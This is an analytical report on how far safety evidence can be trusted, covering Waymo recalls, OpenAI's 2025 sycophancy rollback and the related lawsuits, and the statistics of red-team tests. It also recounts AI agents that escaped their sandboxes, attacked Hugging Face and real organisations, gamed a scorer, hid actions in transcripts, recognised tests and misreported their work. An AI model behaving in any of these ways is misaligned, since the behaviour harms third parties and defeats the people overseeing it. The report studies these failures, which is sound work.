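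Something similar happened on freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents of cars driving into closed construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The company had stopped freeway trips while it worked on the problem, and Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says it resumed them in the summer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November.

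SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that California's DMV then barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips in every city and filed another recall. It said that no closed-lane incident had caused a collision or injury, so the regulator was again acting on evidence that crash counts don't include.

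On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, one of the cars had stopped at an officer's signal, but when passing traffic hid the officer from view, it drove on and hit another vehicle. Like Cruise's software with the pedestrian, Waymo's had not properly accounted for a person it could no longer see. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

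Federal investigators are also looking into a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. If Waymo is right, the case may be evidence in favour of the software.

### One fault in every car

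Driverless cars that run the same software share its faults, whereas one human driver's bad habit doesn't spread to other drivers overnight. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. Waymo then recalled 3,791 cars, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

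Shared software also makes repairs faster. On the day of the flood, Waymo restricted its cars in bad weather, and the interim update reached every affected car. No regulator could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. Whether faster repairs outweigh the danger of a shared fault depends on how much harm the fault does before someone notices it.

Calculations based on miles treat each mile as an independent trial, so they do not measure the danger of a faulty update well. Suppose that every major update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that kills 50 people before the company can stop the fleet. Twenty updates would pass without such a disaster 82% of the time. The number of trials is 20, however far the cars drive, and a clean record would put the upper bound on the risk at about 14% per update.

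### Whether earlier miles still count after an update

A company that changes its software may remove one fault and add another. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. They argue that engineers have to run the new version for a long time without seeing a new fault before they can be confident that the fix hasn't added one. On the strictest reading, each update would reset the count of miles to zero.

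That rule would be workable for Waymo when measuring injuries. Its cars in four cities had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 262.7 million by June 2026, an average of about 3.5 million a week between those dates. At that rate, a new version would cover 14 million miles in four weeks. Human drivers would have about 53 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars would have about nine at their usual rate, so a serious decline in safety would soon be visible. Four weeks would show almost nothing about deaths, and the fleet would need about 18 months on one version to drive 275 million miles.

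Restarting the mile count from zero after an update seems too strict, because most updates leave much of the system unchanged. The reduction in injury crashes was 80% over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles and 82% over 271.3 million. This consistency suggests that the older miles help predict how often the newer software will injure people.

However, cumulative totals can hide a recent decline in safety. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes over the last 14 million of those 271.3 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Publishing the crash rate for each software version would reveal the change.

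Miles driven before an update are also better evidence about some kinds of driving than others. If an update changes how cars respond to school buses, their earlier record at ordinary intersections may remain almost as informative as before. The most important evidence about their behavior around school buses starts on 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was in place, and it already includes repeated violations.

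## A ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn within days

ChatGPT, like Waymo's cars, changes whenever its maker releases new software. No outside body has to approve ChatGPT's updates, so their only approval comes from OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the AI model that then powered ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the pursuit of human approval at the expense of better answers. On Monday OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two posts on the episode.

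### What changed in training

The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains an update. Developers first train the model on a broad set of ideal replies written by people or other models. Then the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal.

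The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

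Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but an example with invented numbers shows how they could still fail together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.2w in total and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering reply scores higher once w is above 0.4. Three changes that each add 0.15 to w would all pass if developers tested them one at a time, but together they raise w from 0 to 0.45, and training starts to favour flattery.

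### The checks before release

OpenAI put the combined update through its usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model's replies felt in practice | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
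| A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The offline tests were therefore unlikely to detect sycophancy, and their good results were weak evidence that the update was free of it.

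Winning the A/B test made it more likely that the update was sycophantic, because a flattering update is likely to do well in a test of what people like. Suppose that 10% of candidate updates are badly sycophantic, and that these win their A/B tests 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. Of 1,000 candidates, 80 sycophantic updates and 540 others would win. A winning update would then have a 13% probability of being sycophantic, up from 10% before the test. A bigger trial might have solved the problem for the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield, but a bigger A/B test would not have solved this one, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

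The update had good test results, but some expert testers had doubts about it. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' warning was vague. Nobody had flagged sycophancy during the hands-on sessions, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. A company that held back every update over doubts like these might release very little.

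But waiting would have done little harm in this case, because delaying a chatbot's new personality does not leave patients without a treatment. OpenAI could have used the time to find out what felt wrong and write a test for it. When Frances Kelsey thought the thalidomide file was too positive, she asked for more data.

### How users exposed the fault

OpenAI said that the update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists who wanted to cover the problem had already contacted him.

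Late on Sunday, before the full rollback, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The change removed much of the problem within about three days of the first release. By comparison, Vioxx stayed on sale for more than four years after a trial first showed extra heart attacks.

Software is easier to withdraw than a drug, and this fault was also unusually easy to notice. Users could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier, and an absurd compliment is obvious to the person who gets it. A version that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use for much longer.

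OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, which is a weaker claim than saying it was free of sycophancy. After the rollback, GPT-4o stayed in OpenAI's consumer app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

### Changes to the release process

After the rollback, OpenAI announced several changes to how it approves updates:

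- It would treat problems of behaviour as reasons to block a release, including deception, an unsuitable personality and hallucination (confident false statements). This would apply even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before its general release.
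- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

A sycophancy test would probably catch a repeat of the April fault, much as Merck designed its RotaTeq trial to catch a risk like RotaShield's. Such a test would do little to reveal a fault that nobody has thought of yet. The promise to act on testers' impressions is more useful for that, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it, since the company both collects and interprets the impressions. OpenAI also acknowledged that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it find subtler problems, which means the public will discover some of them.

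### How a small percentage becomes a million people

OpenAI also said it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

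ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The calculation is simple:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania

The totals can't be added together, because some people show both kinds of sign. They are also uncertain. If the software that looks for these signs wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would wrongly flag 400,000 people a week. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

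These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people may have been suicidal before they opened the app, and its replies might help them, hurt them or make no difference. To estimate harm, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who used a different version of ChatGPT or didn't use it at all.

The figures do show how many people a rare fault could reach. If 1% of the 1.2 million received a seriously harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week. A small trial could miss the problem, because only about 15 in 10,000 users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if the update made ChatGPT worse for all 15 and they all disliked it, the overall approval rate would fall by only 0.15 percentage points.

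### Harm that appears only in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short conversations than in long ones. As a conversation grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions the intent to die, but many messages later gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

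A test that sends one message and grades one reply cannot find this fault. Even if a million short exchanges produced no failures, the failure rate in long ones could still be high.

Longer conversations are riskier even if the safeguards don't weaken. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a conversation with 300 replies has about a 26% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. The chance is higher if the safeguards also weaken during the conversation.

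Tests of long conversations are harder to write because what a person types next depends on the model's last reply, so a script prepared in advance soon stops making sense. Developers can partly avoid this by testing a new model on past conversations, a method covered later.

Warning signs may also be spread across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request can look harmless unless the model knows what the user wrote in an earlier chat. The company therefore stores short "safety summaries" of such details for a limited time, for use in rare cases of serious risk.

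### Do newer models respond better?

In October 2025 OpenAI published test results for an updated version of GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. Software graded the model's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three areas. In a separate test, psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 replies from the new and older models.

| Area | Acceptable replies, August version of GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, October version | Fall in undesired replies from GPT-4o to the October version, judged by clinicians |
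|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 42% |

These scores can't be applied to the 1.2 million people above, because OpenAI chose conversations in which its models were likely to fail. That choice may also exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. For example, if two equally good models each fail at random on 10% of prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts on which the older model failed, the older model scores 0% and the newer one about 90%.

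OpenAI's estimates from ordinary use avoid this problem. They show a 65% fall in unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm, and the same fall for psychosis and mania. However, they depend on the company's own software for finding such conversations and its own definition of a good reply. The clinicians agreed with each other on what a good reply was 71% to 77% of the time.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations on a new set of difficult cases. In May 2026, it reported that further updates had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it did not publish the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative increase in the share of safe replies, that share was at most about 67% before the updates, since a higher share would now exceed 100%. The May tests were therefore probably much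 harder than the October ones, and the results can't be read as a single trend.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, on cases where the warning signs were spread over several conversations. Safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI again did not give the starting rates.

Newer models probably respond better to people in distress, since the automated grades, the clinicians' judgments and the estimates from ordinary use all suggest an improvement. But the evidence comes from the company that makes the product, and it covers the quality of replies, not whether fewer people came to harm.

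### Lawsuits and OpenAI's defence

In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the family also accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

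OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT and says the family quoted the chats selectively.

If the count is right, ChatGPT often gave the response OpenAI intended. But the count doesn't show how it behaved in the rest of the conversations, and OpenAI has said that ChatGPT can answer correctly early in a long chat and harmfully later. A harmful reply also wouldn't by itself prove that ChatGPT caused the death, because people who never used it die by suicide too, just as people who never took Vioxx have heart attacks. The court can at least read the full chats, which OpenAI has submitted under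 seal.

In another case, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after several weeks of chats with GPT-4o, during which she stopped taking her seizure medicine. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days. The New York Times found that she had expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. OpenAI replied that the model is no longer available and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Even if that is true, it does not show that GPT-4o was safe when she used it. No court had ruled on the allegations when her parents sued in October 2026.

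The main group of cases is still at an early stage. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined 12 California lawsuits, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding and paused them until a trial judge took over. In August the new judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to pause it.

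Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. These cases may therefore test how much evidence a company needs before telling the public that a chatbot is safe.

In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company argued that ChatGPT is a changing online service rather than a product, so the law on defective products does not apply, and that its conversations are protected speech. Wyeth and Monsanto could argue that a federal agency had approved their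 labels, but OpenAI itself had approved ChatGPT's release.

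## Frontier AI models in 2026: what clean safety tests did and did not show

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also decide for themselves when to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Each company tests a new model before release and publishes some of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model.

Some of these tests measure ability, such as whether a model can break into a practice computer network. Others measure behaviour, such as whether the model keeps to the user's task or how well its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI ran new automated attacks on the model's safeguards, checked that attacks from earlier rounds no longer worked, and simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks.

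Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such tests mostly show whether a model ever produces dangerous content, and seldom show how much more harm a person could do with the model than with a search engine. Scores on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, also tend to rise as models become generally more capable, so a better score may not mean a company has made its model safer.

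### "Found no cases", "cannot" and "cannot rule out"

Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for break-ins like four it already knew about, and reported that it "found no other cases of similar or worse severity". How strongly this suggests that there were no other such cases depends on how likely the search was to find them.

"The model cannot do this" is a strong claim, because it covers every prompt, tool and amount of time anyone might give the model. Failed attempts are poor evidence for it and cannot prove it, however many there are. One success that testers can reproduce would show that the model has the ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, remained unsolved by any OpenAI model as of July 2026. The models may have lacked the skill or needed more time,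 or the tasks may have been impossible.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under the company's rules, a critical model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that within a month OpenAI had classified Astra as critical and still released it, but limited its most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

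The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A company can truthfully say both "found no cases" and "cannot rule out" about the same results, though the second sounds more alarming. The phrases differ in who has the burden of proof, as they did with Vioxx. Suppose 5 of 20 volunteers complete a risky laboratory task with a model's help, and 2 of 20 complete it without help. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 11, so the model might make success about 11 times as likely.

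Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to choose the smallest increase that would matter, such as a fivefold one, before the experiment starts. Researchers should claim safety only if the results rule out an increase that large, as Merck required of its RotaTeq trial.

### What 520 harmless replies show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result shows about a model's safety. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a security company, but its mathematics is easy to check. One main example is AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. If a model gives no harmful reply to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is about 0.58% by the rule of three. Kaur's exact figure is 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

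The table shows how often models with different true rates would pass. The last column gives the probability, after a clean result, that a model has the rate in the first column rather than half that rate, assuming the two were equally likely before the test.

| True rate of harmful replies | Chance of no harmful reply to 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% | Probability of the higher rate after a clean result |
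|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 50% |

A clean result is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100, because a model with that rate would give about five harmful replies on average, so even one harmful reply would be mildly reassuring. A clean result is much weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, and a single failure then matters more. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, one harmful reply raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%, while a clean result lowers it only to 44%.

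Kaur examined eight sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. On every set, a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would have at least a 5% chance of passing. Larger sets would help, but if 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that a model has the higher failure rate when that rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

The number of prompts needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator would need 915 clean replies for a harm with a rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

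The paper's weak point is that it assumes its rates, because companies have published few real ones. Its eight sets of prompts also measure different things. One tests whether models wrongly refuse safe requests, so it was not meant to certify that a model is harmless.

Developers also run larger tests. If a behaviour never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, the upper bound on its rate would be 1 in 18,000, but test tasks are often not independent.

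### Why related prompts count for less

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template by changing a few words. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others too, so the second version adds less evidence than the first. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between replies within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts count for about 153. The upper bound then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. If every prompt in a family always had the same result, 520 prompts would count for only 21.

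Anthropic's system card for Claude 2, an older model, shows a related problem. Testers gave the model 328 prompts and recorded a harmful reply for four of them, or 1.2%. But they collected five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful reply was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 replies were harmful. The rate per reply matters more to users, because each user normally sees one reply.

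In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

### Checking that a test can find the fault

A few attempts by skilled attackers can reveal more than a fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to provoke harmful behaviour and adapt their methods as they go. Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a new model has a 50% probability of being dangerous before the test and the red team fails against it, that probability falls to 10%. Kaur calculates that a fixed test for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

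If the red team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the same failure lowers the probability of danger only from 50% to 40%. A red team's success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough to show how good its test is.

The team can estimate that success rate only with a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a red team found nothing because the model was safe or because its methods were weak. Before the ChatGPT update of April 2025, for example, OpenAI could have learned that its tests missed sycophancy by running them on a deliberately sycophantic model.

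Red teams can also exaggerate how much testing they have done. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. To run a second, someone has to start over without using what the first person learned.

### From test prompts to real users

Even a very large clean test doesn't show that harm will be rare in ordinary use unless the test prompts resemble what users will type. A model could answer every test prompt safely and still fail on a kind of request that makes up most of its real traffic. Anyone who relies on the result has to assume, or show, that the model has no such failure.

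Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. The difference is partly intentional, because the prompts imitate people who want to cause harm and most users don't want to. A fairer comparison would use messages from real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

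According to Bengio and colleagues, success at hard tasks is a less reliable sign of success at easier ones in AI models than in people. They describe systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. A model that does well on a difficult safety test may likewise fail in a situation that looks simpler to its testers.

### Models that recognise a test

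Unlike a vaccine, which has the same effect inside and outside a trial, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested (called evaluation awareness) and behave differently. It may also deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", hiding a dangerous ability that appears only after release.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. They conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

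Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests but recognises 800 of them as tests. If its behaviour in those 800 reveals nothing about ordinary use, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. If it recognises all 1,000, the tests set no upper bound. Testers often look for signs of recognition in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. But Anthropic points out that this reasoning does not always include everything that influences a model's behaviour.

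Evaluation awareness can also make a positive control misleading. If the new model recognises the test and the control model does not, the test will seem better at catching faults in the new model than it is.

These problems make OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra hard to interpret. OpenAI says Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier model, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But the AI publication Transformer, citing the system card, reports that Astra is "remarkably aware of being evaluated" and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can score better on alignment tests while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

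Astra may score better than Sol because it behaves better, because it is better at recognising tests, or both. Testers cannot tell which from the scores alone. They could compare Astra's behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour in tests it does not, though this gets harder as its reasoning becomes less reliable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a different result. It found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be true, because a model may behave better on ordinary coding tasks and worse in a hacking exercise. But a buyer who had read only that Astra was "better aligned" would not expect AISI's result.

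### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to know what they could do. They worked as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no internet access or contact with agents on other tasks.

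The agents got around both restrictions by exploiting flaws in a service that the sandboxes used to install software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took control of servers there and obtained a limited amount of private data.

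Two of the three investigators work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Many agents already had the right answers but reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had got them. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

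A review at release would have come too late to prevent the attack, if it had come at all. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the attack, and the harm happened during a test meant to help the company decide what safeguards its models needed.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May, a team at the company saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage of the software service. Security staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

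OpenAI argues that its public products are much better protected. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. If that result holds, the attack is weak evidence that ChatGPT's users were in similar danger, and safety tests of the public product would have shown little about how the same models behaved inside the company.

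OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. A system adjusted to detect one known kind of attack may be worse at detecting others.

The attack also undermined two assumptions that make test results easy to count. The first is that each run is a separate trial. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed how they would behave together. During the main attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in, although a few refused.

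The second assumption is that the records are accurate. The investigators found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The observed changes were all small, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. Still, anyone who reads a transcript to judge a model's safety is relying on a record that the model may have altered.

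The investigation also had limits. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their report. They took no payment from OpenAI and said that, apart from the removals they marked in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, across six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

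Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. A test with 520 runs would have a 98% chance of missing behaviour that rare. But the figure is a poor estimate of the models' tendencies, because some of the 141,006 runs may have given the model no opportunity to attack a real system. The rate would then be higher among the runs that did.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that the first search had missed. It then searched the 481 million records mentioned earlier and found nothing else as serious. The search also found all four known incidents, which served as a positive control. That is good evidence, but four cases are too few to show that the search rarely misses incidents. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

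Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company thought they believed it. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said about themselves. It now blames the models' tendency to explain away evidence that their targets were real and their willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

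In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and fifteen real systems ran it. Researchers later restarted the model from various points in the record and gave it clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. It stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In another case, an internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic gave this as one reason for "cautious optimism". But when researchers restarted the model from points in the record of that run, it continued the attack most of the time. The original result came from a single trial and was probably luck.

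Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that such serious faults were present. Its system cards had described milder forms of both faults, but nobody had tested the models in a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no solution within the permitted area. Anthropic has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain.

In one version of the new test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to about 30% of the time. Even a small test could detect rates this high, so the main weakness of the earlier tests was probably that they left out the conditions in which the fault appears, rather than that they were too small.

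It is less certain whether the 30% applies to the real world. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly writing that they were in a simulation. They might stop if the target were real, or they might wrongly decide that a real target was simulated, as Mythos 5 appeared to do. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it first found. That supports its decisions to release products with those safeguards, but the tests ran without the safeguards. One kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as having no real stakes.

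Independent testers can cause harm in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that AISI reported an incident from its own tests on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not another case of a faulty sandbox.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Safety tests can also stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

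Tests find faults like these easily. If a model exceeds its authority in 1 task out of 20, a test of 100 independent tasks has less than a 1% chance of missing it. Testers don't need to guess an unusual situation in advance, because the model has opportunities to overstep in ordinary work.

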